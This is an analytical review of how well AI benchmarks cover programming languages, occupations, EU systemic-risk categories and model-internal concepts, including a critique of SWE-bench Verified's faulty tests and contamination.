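The shares for C++ (0.741) and Rust (0.478), in the middle of the language column, are odd because HumanEval, the only dedicated code benchmark among the 19 listed sources, is entirely in Python. The others mostly test general knowledge, reasoning, maths or following instructions. A separate table on scoring names a few more sets, mainly of chat prompts, but none is dedicated to code. Some of the general sets may contain requests for C++ or Rust code, but they seem unlikely to contain enough to explain shares that high.

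More likely, GPT-5 mini counted some Python items as relevant to other languages. It was instructed to consider whether the skills needed for an item would apply directly to the user's task, and a problem about sorting a list could easily pass that test for C++. The shares would then reflect both what the database contains and GPT-5 mini's estimate of how well Python ability carries over to each language. Only tests of models in several languages can show whether that estimate is right. Neither the database's contents nor skill transfer obviously explains why Rust has a higher share than JavaScript, which suggests that some of the column is noise.

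The coverage numbers would probably have been different with another judge, because the experiment counts only items labelled "relevant" and judges differ in how readily they apply that label. When Diddee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grade the search results from their earlier precision tests, it labelled about 49% of them relevant, compared with about 57% for GPT-5 mini. The two models still ranked the results similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

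The choice of database matters even more. The one used here has no benchmark with coding tasks in several languages, although such benchmarks exist, and adding one could completely change the language column. The result therefore describes one collection of mostly general-purpose tests, not the whole field of code benchmarks. But the lean towards Python also appears elsewhere. *Inspect Evals*, a repository of ready-to-run tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists at least three coding tests that use only Python: HumanEval, SWE-bench and one that asks for short programs.

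Diddee and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. A language model chose the variants, and no practitioner confirmed that they were the ones that matter. People didn't check the relevance labels in the coverage experiment, because doing so would have been expensive. The tool can find gaps only in the benchmarks it indexes. They recommend using the results to notice disparities worth inspecting, not to decide which variants deserve more tests. Elsewhere, they describe some variants as nearly absent from benchmarks, but the evidence supports that only for the benchmarks they searched.

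For the Go team, the list of results is more useful than the share. The team could search for the kind of Go program it writes, read the top 20 items and count how many are in Go. If only two are, then however GPT-5 mini rates the other 18, the collection offers the team little direct evidence.

### When relevant items rank models differently

Even if a search returns many relevant items, they may rank models differently from another test of the same skill. Diddee and colleagues checked this for needs that already have a dedicated benchmark, such as NutriBench for estimating nutrients from descriptions of meals. They ran eight small open models on each dedicated benchmark and on the items BenchBrowser found for the same need, to see whether both sets ranked the models in the same order. The models have about 4 to 14 billion parameters and are far behind today's best.

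They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Eight models form 28 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders, then, with no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{28}$$

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and it is 0 when the rankings agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. If they agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7, tau is (21 − 7)/28, or 0.5.

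A low tau could result from small samples alone. BenchBrowser returned between 44 and 79 items for each need, and a ranking based on 44 items is unreliable even if they all come from the same benchmark. So Diddee and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of the dedicated benchmark, each about as large as the set of search results, and averaged the tau between each subset's ranking and the full benchmark's. From that average they subtracted the tau between the search results and equally small samples of the dedicated benchmark. For example, if the random subsets average 0.9 and the search results reach 0.2, the gap is 0.7. A gap near zero means that the search results rank the models about as well as a random subset of the benchmark would.

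The main results cover the ten needs for which people rated the search results as at least partly relevant on average. Diddee and colleagues found gaps from 0.17, for questions related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, to 1.23, for riddles. The gap was 1.11 for questions about human organs and 1.04 for questions about Hinduism. Tau can't be higher than 1, so a gap above 1 means that the tau for the search results was negative. For these three needs, the two sets of items ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order.

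The Hinduism case shows how this can happen. The dedicated benchmark, BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task, asks multiple-choice questions, such as which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The search also returned passages from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can continue a text sensibly, including one from a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism. Some of the top models on the multiple-choice questions ranked almost last on the HellaSwag items. A model could continue the guide well without knowing the facts that the Hindu Knowledge questions test.

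Diddee and colleagues read the items behind such reversals and identified three causes. The first is a change in format and scoring, as in the Hinduism case. The second is that two benchmarks defined the same skill differently. For "solving puzzles", an item in one benchmark requires the model to count coloured objects on a desk, while in another a beginner wants help with a crossword. The third is a move from a bare exercise to a task with a context. For "writing programs", a HumanEval item requires a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold, while an item in InfoBench, a test of following instructions, is set in a job interview where the user has already thought of an algorithm.

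These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. Testing them would require asking the same questions in two formats, or running the same exercise with and without the interview. The procedure may also have caused some of the disagreement. The researchers wrote five descriptions of each need, ran a search for each description, and scored each model on the results of whichever one gave that model its highest accuracy. Two models could therefore be scored on different items, which might explain part of the difference in their ranks.

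For the academic topics in the paper, by contrast, the models' scores on the search results correlated fairly well with their scores on the dedicated tests. But the database for those searches contained only MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, the two suites that the dedicated tests came from. Many of the search results must therefore have come from the dedicated tests themselves, or from other tests in much the same format. This would explain the good agreement, and it fits the idea that format causes much of the poor agreement elsewhere.

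Conflicting rankings and thin coverage can each occur without the other. Hinduism had a dedicated task and 44 search results, so counting them would not have revealed a shortage, yet the rankings conflicted. Benchmarks that rank models in the same order can also all leave out Go. Adding items wouldn't resolve a conflict between two tests of Hinduism, because someone would still have to decide which test is closer to the intended use.

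The coverage experiment is evidence for the first premise of the argument about misleading scores, that items concentrate on some variants. The ranking experiment gives some support to the second, that models' results differ between variants, at least where the facet is format or context. It doesn't compare programming languages, though two of its needs are close to programming. The gap was only 0.24 for finding common substrings, a standard exercise in algorithms. It was 1.06 for writing one-line Python programs, but people had rated the search results for that need too low for the main analysis.

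## Comparing benchmarks with a fixed list of jobs, risks or concepts

BenchBrowser's results don't give the share of a collection that tests each variant. To measure that share, an evaluator can first list everything the tests should cover, then match each test item to the entries it fits and count the items under each entry. Any entry without items is a gap, and the counts for the other entries give the item shares (*q*) in the error formula.

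The comparison depends heavily on where the list comes from. Researchers have used lists of jobs from a government database, risks from a code that accompanies an EU law, and concepts from inside a language model.

### Jobs in the US economy

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, checked how well benchmarks for AI agents represent human work. An agent is a model that acts in an environment such as a web browser, observes the result and acts again. They gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and made two lists from O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. One list has 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The other has 41 work activities that recur across jobs, such as getting information or working with computers.

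GPT-5 read each task's instructions alongside the lists and returned every entry that the task involved. Wang and colleagues then calculated coverage. For a set of items *E* and a list *T*,

$$c(E,T)=\frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

where φ(*E*) is the set of entries that match at least one item, and *P*(*T*) is the full set of entries. This measures breadth and ignores balance.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). Activities are easier to cover because one task can involve several of them. An accounting task, for example, might require getting information, analysing data and coordinating with colleagues, all within one job family.

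Benchmark items are spread across job families much less evenly than the breadth of coverage suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the items were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a job family that they put at 7.6% of US employment. Management had 1.4% of the items, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. These percentages are based on a total of 19,179, which exceeds the number of tasks given to GPT-5, so an item apparently counts once for every job family it matches. If so, legal work has about 58 matches across all 43 benchmarks, though a single match would be enough for it to count as covered.

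These jobs have few items even though people do most of the work on a computer. Another model classed each occupation's tasks as digital or physical, and it counted 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work as digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and easy to check automatically. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of gaps and didn't test it.

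A benchmark's size is weak evidence of its breadth. The table compares three benchmarks from the collection. OpenAI's GDPval consists of professional tasks from many occupations.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Items | Job families (of 23) | Work activities (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to Python projects | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| GDPval | Professional work | 220 | 11 | 24 |

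GDPval has about a tenth as many items as SWE-bench but covers more than three times as many job families and activities. It is the better guide to whether a model could help across an economy, though a rough one for any single job family. If each item matched two families, each family would have 40 items on average, and a pass rate of 50% on 40 items has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. SWE-bench is more informative about repairing Python code, but the table would look the same if all of SWE-bench's projects were in Go, because neither the list of job families nor the list of activities separates programming languages.

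The mapping contains errors. In the main text, Wang and colleagues report a check of 90 items in which two people and the model agreed about 91% of the time on job families and 89% on activities. Their appendix instead describes three graduate students who graded 20 items from each benchmark and accepted 92% and 93% of the model's answers. The results are similar, although the descriptions don't match. The graduate students also saw the model's answer before judging it, which can raise agreement. An error rate of nearly 10% matters little for the overall picture, but it is large compared with a share of 0.3%. We can safely conclude that legal work has very few items, but not that it has fewer than architecture and engineering.

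Breadth may be slightly higher than reported, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 read only 10,288 of the tasks to save money. For most of the large benchmarks, they stopped sampling at about 300 tasks, once new batches added little coverage. They tested this stopping rule by reshuffling the tasks already in the sample, which can't show what the remaining tasks contain.

The collection also includes only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that many kinds of work with few agent tasks are well covered by older tests that ask for a single answer. The gap in legal work is therefore a lack of agent tests, and there may be plenty of question-and-answer tests of law. For physical work, they found only two suitable benchmarks and advise caution about the results.

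Weighting jobs by employment is reasonable for someone asking how AI might affect the labour market. It is less suitable for a software company choosing a coding assistant, because a collection full of programming tasks may be about right for that company's needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better software skills could speed up work in other fields. They also offer a second set of weights, employment multiplied by median salary, which makes the shortage of management tasks look worse.

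Wang and colleagues weight each activity by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the activity is to that job. The two activities with the most benchmark items, getting information and working with computers, have 3.1% and 2.4% of the total weight. The average across the 41 activities is 2.4%, so neither is unimportant, although Wang and colleagues present their shares as small. The imbalance arises because many items test these two activities and very few test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

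### The same activities, mapped by hand

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) used the same 41 activities but got a quite different result. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, was building a system for comparing models for banking work. The system draws on 452 public benchmarks, ten times as many as the agent study, but they cover only 24 of the activities. The other 17 are physical and managerial, such as operating vehicles, staffing and negotiating.

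At least 11 activities must therefore have items in one mapping and no benchmark in the other. This is partly because Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks on physical work and two on social interaction, and one of the social benchmarks, Sotopia, covers 19 activities by itself. The methods also differ, as GPT-5 labelled individual tasks, while Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by hand according to what each mainly measures.

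Hudson calls the mapping a candidate that has not been validated, and some assignments are generous. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks. Nine are versions of MMLU, and another is WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Two versions of HealthBench, a medical test, fit the category better. The total of 452 also overstates the variety, since the MMMU benchmark's validation questions appear under three slightly different names. So even with an official list that both studies accept, the number of covered entries depends heavily on who does the mapping and how strictly.

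### Risks named in an EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Code lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and propensities, such as a tendency to make things up.

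Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked 194,955 benchmark questions against 13 of these capabilities and nine propensities. They chose five benchmarks whose questions might be relevant, including MMLU, from those that five leading AI developers report. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written academic questions. Experts and three models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers used it to label the whole set. A question could have several labels.

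The table shows the largest and smallest counts.

| Entry | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing several modalities, such as text and images | Capability | 9,502 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 |
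| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | Capability | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

The agreement scores are weak support for the bottom half of the table. Only five questions in the whole set had the autonomy label, so a sample of 597 probably contained none of them, and the kappas must mostly reflect common labels. The zeros are still believable because the six benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions, commonsense puzzles and questions about stereotypes, which are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself.

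Some of the large counts are less credible. Prandi and colleagues note that most of the 9,502 questions counted as involving several modalities are pure text, such as geometry questions that describe a diagram. They also note that a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question counts as a hallucination, which is why MMLU supplies over 88,000 of the questions in the hallucination row.

The result for the propensity to use capabilities in harmful ways is also odd. Nearly all the questions assigned to it come from Humanity's Last Exam, and Prandi and colleagues conclude that this risk has a very high priority in the exam. Their breakdown puts 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions under harmful use, the same number under hallucination and 1,855 under unreliable performance. It seems more likely that Gemini gave the same three labels to most of the questions than that three-quarters of an academic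 test concerns harmful behaviour.

Grouping the entries leaves more room for judgement. The Code lists four broad risks without assigning capabilities and propensities to them, so Prandi and colleagues did that themselves. They counted hallucination and bias as parts of harmful manipulation, and so report that 88.2% of the questions bear on it. The entry for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people has only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total. Loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model, has 844 questions, of which 813 come from the entry on misalignment with human values and 31 from other entries. Most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories.

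The zeros don't show that nobody tests for these risks. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding benchmarks, which are a likely place to find tests of AI research skills. The collection that Wang and colleagues used includes MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark that tests agents on machine-learning engineering, so a public test of at least part of "automated AI research and development" already existed. The survey of developers' reports also lists tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. These aren't among the six benchmarks either, and including them could have raised the count of 17. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety tests exist, many of them confidential, and say that they focus on the evidence developers commonly publish. Their result is good evidence that six popular benchmarks don't cover the Code, but it doesn't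 support the broader claim that standard methods for detecting these capabilities are lacking.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) later pooled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks with the Code in mind, and sorted them under its four broad risks, including loss of control. This fills part of the gap, but it is unclear whether all five empty entries now have tests, because a benchmark on deception would count towards loss of control without testing self-replication.

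Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is still uneven. In one of their checks, two AI judges graded the same 12,039 answers, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. These counts are only a rough guide to coverage because they exclude answers that a fixed key could grade, so the shares of items may differ.

Their user study is relevant to the premise that readers take a score to describe a whole capability. After exploring the project's public dashboard, 20 of 21 participants rated their own understanding of what a score represents at 4 or 5 out of 5, but only 10 gave that rating to their understanding of what a score does not represent. The sample is small and the ratings are subjective.

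### Concepts inside a language model

People wrote the lists of jobs and risks. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to draw their list of concepts from what a model has learned.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because several ideas can share one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to translate the numbers into a much larger set of features and then rebuild the original numbers from them. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea, such as football or loops in a program. Another language model labels each feature based on the texts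 that activate it most strongly. Bohacek and colleagues call the features concepts and the full set a concept dictionary.

To measure coverage, they run every benchmark item through the model and record how active each concept is. They average over the tokens in an item so that long items don't dominate. If *s* is this average for concept *c* on item *i*, and the dictionary has *K* concepts, the coverage of *c* in benchmark *b* is

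$$\chi^{(b,c)}=\frac{\sum_{i\in b}s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i\in b}s_{c',i}}$$

A concept's coverage is its total activity in the benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts. If a dictionary had four concepts with totals of 6, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 2, and their coverage would be 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average each concept's coverage over the benchmarks and call the concept missing if the result is practically zero.

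Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and social bias. The benchmarks covered a few concepts heavily and most only a little. One of the ten most covered was English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. All ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts (about 1%), including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

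Coverage hardly changed when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the items. When they used the dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, the distribution had a similar shape and the same broad themes appeared at the top and bottom, but the individual concepts didn't match one to one. Broad themes are therefore more reliable evidence of a gap than any single entry among the 314.

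As Bohacek and colleagues state, the method can find a missing concept only if the concept is in the dictionary. If a model had learned nothing about concurrency in Go, the dictionary would have no feature for it, and the method would find no gap in a suite that had no items on it. The Go team might be more worried about topics like this, which are absent from both the model and the tests, than about topics that the model represents and the tests omit.

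The dictionary has no target weights either. Each concept counts equally towards the average, including near-duplicates, so a dictionary with ten football concepts gives football ten times the weight of a subject with one. The number of concepts per subject depends on the dictionary's size and the texts its builders used for training, not on a decision about how much each subject should matter.

### Whether a missing concept was relevant

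Much of what a benchmark omits is irrelevant to what it tests. Nine of the ten benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of the concepts. With another model's dictionary, the concepts missing from Social IQA included code comments, which a test of reasoning about social situations doesn't need.

Bohacek and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which of Llama's concepts could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. It classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of them as relevant, depending on the benchmark. Since most concepts were irrelevant to any given benchmark, a raw count of missing concepts is a poor measure of a benchmark's faults. In a separate step, they used Gemini to identify missing concepts that a benchmark ought to include. For AGI Eval, a set of questions from human exams, it selected "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". However, an exam question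 can require a student to assess evidence without mentioning the need to do so.

The same problem affects the missing concepts about an assistant's behaviour. For the ten benchmarks, the method analyses only the questions, not the model's answers. A question that calls for a polite refusal or a request for more information usually contains neither, so some of these concepts may be missing even if the questions test the behaviour well.

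Concept labels can also be misleading. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the concepts missing from the whole suite included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". Two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist entirely of maths problems, so the feature with that label probably responds to something much narrower.

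The most convincing gaps are those Bohacek and colleagues confirmed without the autoencoder. Compilation and computer security were among the least-covered concepts in SWE-bench, and none of the benchmark's 12 projects is a compiler or a security tool. That is a real gap for a company that writes security software. In MMLU, low scores for pairs of concepts such as Cuba and military conflict suggested that the benchmark had no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and a keyword search and a manual review confirmed this.

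It is less certain whether those two omissions matter, because a history test can only sample its subject. The two missing events would suggest poor coverage if MMLU had few questions on the Cold War or the modern Middle East in general. Checking this would require counting the questions on each period and region.

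## How much code benchmarks concentrate on Python, and why

In *Position*, a paper that argues for stricter standards, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) collected 672 code benchmarks published from 2014 to 2025 and recorded what each one contains. Python appears in 409 of them, Java in 229 and C++ in 160. The benchmarks use 67 languages in total, and each of the other 64 appears in 160 or fewer.

### Counting benchmarks, items or citations

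Most of the code benchmarks in Cao and colleagues' collection include Python, but the exact share is unclear. The paper gives 71.5%, which is 409 out of 572, but it states a total of 672, which would make the share 60.9%. It mentions 572 benchmarks in several other places, so that number probably comes from an earlier version of the collection. If the 409 does too, the 100 benchmarks added later could have raised the share to as much as 75.7%.

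The counts for the three leading languages add up to 798 because a benchmark in several languages counts once under each. A benchmark with 90 Python items and 10 Go items adds one to each language's count. The Python count of 409 therefore includes both all-Python tests like HumanEval and tests in a dozen languages, so it can't be used as *q*, the share of items, in the error formula.

Python's share of a collection can be very different when counted by items instead of benchmarks. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Syme and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several well-known benchmarks. APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites, with solutions in Python, and AixBench has 161 tasks from Java projects. In a collection of those two and HumanEval, Python would account for two-thirds of the benchmarks and 98% of the items.

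A third way to measure Python's share is to weight benchmarks by citations, since some get far more attention than others. This would probably raise the share, because the heavily cited HumanEval, SWE-bench and MBPP (a set of short exercises from Google with more than 2,000 citations) are all in Python.

The collection is also very young, with 210 benchmarks from 2024 and 316 from 2025. Cao and colleagues report a sharp rise in Rust, from a handful of benchmarks before 2024 to 27 in 2024 and 29 in 2025 (they give the two-year total as 57). But Rust's share of new benchmarks fell from about 13% to 9% between those two years, because the total grew faster. The move towards tests that involve a whole software project is much clearer. New benchmarks of this kind rose from 35 in 2024 to 97 in 2025 (95 according to the paper's appendix), and their share of all new benchmarks rose from 17% to about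 30%.

### Inside SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also draw unevenly on different projects within a single language. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the benchmark's 500 tasks come from one of its 12 projects, Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. Even for a Python team, the benchmark's relevance may therefore depend on how much the team's code resembles Django.

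The tasks are mostly small repairs. An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classed 87% as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers try six of the tasks, and four rated as 15-minute fixes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to be conclusive, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

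Brand and Denain trace the small tasks to the way the benchmark was built. It included only code changes that came with changes to the tests, which favoured small, isolated bugs. Reviewers later removed issues with unclear descriptions, although engineers often have to work from them. Both steps made the grading more reliable but the tasks less typical of software work.

The mix of short and long tasks had a large effect on the scores of earlier models. In results that the company Vals AI breaks down by estimated task time, GPT-5.2 solved 75.8% of all tasks, including 89% of those under 15 minutes, 72% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 38% of those between one and four hours. If the three groups counted equally, its score would be about 66%. The same change lowers the score of Claude Opus 5, a newer model, only from 97% to 95%, because it solved at least 90% of the tasks in each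 group.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

That 97% was the best score when Vals AI last updated its results, on September 1, 2026, and two other models had scored above 96%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests as well as contamination. It had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, code could pass one task's tests only if it had a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

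The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. OpenAI did not review the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% were faulty.

These faults make the recent scores look suspicious. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Newer models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests require, and they may also have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the Django version that introduced it.

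So a near-perfect score on this benchmark is weaker evidence about Python than it appears, quite apart from what it leaves out.

### How much Python people use

Whether Python has too many benchmarks depends on how much weight each language should get. Weighting languages by real use is an obvious choice, but there are several ways to measure use.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people, who could each name several languages they used. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* ranks languages by activity on the site. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds checks on data types, took first place in August 2025. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* gives the number of contributors behind that ranking. The analyst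 firm RedMonk (2026) bases its language ranking partly on Stack Overflow discussions.

People choosing an AI coding tool may care more about the code that AI agents write. Amplifying's *Languages* covers 3.4 million pull requests from August 2026 that are publicly marked with the agent that made them. Depending on the agent, Python accounts for 20% to 24% of pull requests and TypeScript for 22% to 43%. The last row of the table combines the agents, weighted by their number of pull requests.

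| Measure of use | Python | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow respondents, 2026 | 58% | JavaScript, 62% |
| GitHub contributors, 2025 | About 2.59 million | TypeScript, 2.63 million |
| RedMonk ranking, 2026 | Second | JavaScript |
| Agent-marked pull requests, August 2026 | About 22% | TypeScript, about 36% |

Python is near the top on every measure, but 58% is the share of survey respondents who use it at all, while 22% is its share of all pull requests. TypeScript's position varies more between measures, as it is first on GitHub but sixth in RedMonk's ranking.

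The agent figures also have large gaps. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying found signs of an agent on only 19.4% of pull requests in August. Part of the difference must come from agents that work through a developer's own account and leave no public trace. Amplifying also assigns each pull request to the project's main language, so a change to a Python script in a TypeScript project counts as TypeScript.

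The survey is the fairest comparison for the benchmark counts, since both allow several languages per entry. Python is only slightly overrepresented by this measure, appearing in 61% to 72% of benchmarks, depending on the base, while 58% of respondents use it. JavaScript is heavily underrepresented. 62% of respondents use it, but it appears in at most 160 benchmarks, which is 28% even on the smaller base. The collection's overall imbalance may therefore be due more to a shortage of JavaScript than to an excess of Python.

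For a single all-Python benchmark, the pull requests are the better comparison because they show how work divides between languages. To match the mix of languages in the agents' pull requests, SWE-bench Verified would need about 78% of its items to be in languages other than Python.

### The case for a Python-heavy collection

Some concentration on Python is reasonable. A collection that weighted languages by how much they are used would include more tasks in Python than in almost any other language, and equal numbers of Python and Erlang tasks would suit very few people.

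Python is also the right language to focus on for some purposes. In a 2024 survey of developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, it was the most common language for AI and machine learning. Someone who wants to know whether models could automate AI research should probably give Python most of the weight, but a collection weighted that way would be a poor guide to whether they could automate web development.

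Using one language also makes it easier to study other facets, such as the length of a task, because differences in score can't come from the language. It also lets a team spend its money on a few hundred carefully checked Python tasks instead of a few dozen in each of ten languages. Careful checking matters because OpenAI found many faults in tasks that people had already reviewed.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on how much a model's pass rates differ between languages. When languages are weighted by the agents' pull requests, the error of an all-Python score is at most 0.78 times the gap between the model's best and worst languages. A gap of 5 points would limit the error to about 4 points, which many readers could accept, but a gap of 30 points would allow an error of more than 23 points.

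These arguments support giving Python a large share, but they don't justify leaving Go out of a collection meant to measure coding in general.

### Why benchmarks use so much Python

Benchmark builders often use what is available, but this seems to explain only part of the focus on Python. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmark authors relied at least partly on convenience sampling. SWE-bench needed public projects with tests, but that explains its small bug fixes better than its choice of language, because plenty of public code exists in other languages. According to It's FOSS, a news site, nearly 80% of new GitHub projects in 2025 used one of six languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ or C#. Researchers have since applied the SWE-bench approach to Java and other languages, so a lack of suitable projects can't have been a complete barrier.

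Automatic checking has a similar role. Cao and colleagues found that 38.2% of code benchmarks grade an answer by running tests and 28.7% by comparing it with an exact expected answer. Both methods take little effort and favour tasks with a definite right answer, but neither requires Python. Builders might choose Python because it runs without a separate compilation step, which may make it easier to test thousands of answers. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the choice for benchmarks that use exact comparison, which doesn't involve running the code.

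The best-documented explanation for the concentration on Python is the reuse of older benchmarks. Cao and colleagues traced which benchmarks borrowed from which, and found that 18% had served as sources for later ones. HumanEval was the most common source, with at least 15 descendants, followed by MBPP. Both are in Python, so benchmarks built from them start with Python problems. This probably has only a modest effect on Python's share of the collection, because 15 benchmarks are about 2% of it and some descendants add languages. Twist and colleagues, for example, used Multi-HumanEval and MBXP, which translate the two sets into languages including Go and Java. The translated problems were still first written for Python, so they are unlikely to test Go's own features, such as its approach to concurrency.

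Researchers' habits may matter as well. People who build AI benchmarks mostly work in machine learning, where Python is the usual language, and they can check Python answers themselves. The JetBrains survey makes this explanation plausible, though it had no question about how people choose a benchmark's language. In one documented example, Twist and colleagues used only Python for an experiment on which code libraries models prefer, even though they were worried about a bias towards Python. Their practical reasons included its many libraries, its easily readable import statements and its prevalence in benchmarks.

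Ignorance of the problem seems a less likely cause. Cao and colleagues surveyed 49 researchers in AI and software engineering, and only a little over 15% were unaware that a benchmark's data should represent its intended scope. But researchers who know this principle may not apply it. In a closer study of 30 prominent or recent benchmarks, they found that 23.3% didn't specify an intended practical use. Without one, a builder has no basis for deciding how many items should be in Go.

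Cao and colleagues' remedy is HOW2BENCH, a checklist of 55 points for designing, building, running, analysing and releasing a code benchmark. Its highest-priority points include deciding which programming languages are in scope and considering whether the data cover the intended capabilities and uses. The checklist doesn't require builders to set a weight for each language. Builders of an all-Python benchmark could meet both points by honestly declaring Python as its scope, but this wouldn't make a collection of benchmarks more balanced.

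### A possible loop between tests and models

The last proposed cause is a feedback loop. Developers train models to do well on Python benchmarks, the models become better at Python and use it more, users write more Python, and benchmark builders have more reason to test it. If this happens, gaps in coverage could contribute to weaknesses in other languages that the benchmarks don't measure.

Twist and colleagues' study is the main evidence about how models choose languages. They took up to 200 problems from each of six benchmarks, removed tasks that referred to a particular language, and asked eight models for three solutions to each problem without naming a language. The models wrote at least one solution in Python for 90% to 97% of the problems, depending on the model.

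In a second experiment, the models wrote the initial code for five kinds of project that Twist and colleagues considered badly suited to Python, such as a fast trading platform. Each model did this 100 times per project. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in eight. Rust, one of the languages the researchers thought most suitable, doesn't appear in the results. The models' choices often differed from their own recommendations. GPT-4o mini used Python for every version of the trading platform, although it ranked Python fifth when asked which languages were best for it.

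These results are good evidence that the eight models had a strong default to Python, but they don't show where it came from. Twist and colleagues only "suspect" a focus on benchmark scores, which would have filled the training data with Python. They didn't examine the training data or compare models with different training. The internet contains a lot of Python anyway, and people who ask for code without naming a language may often want it.

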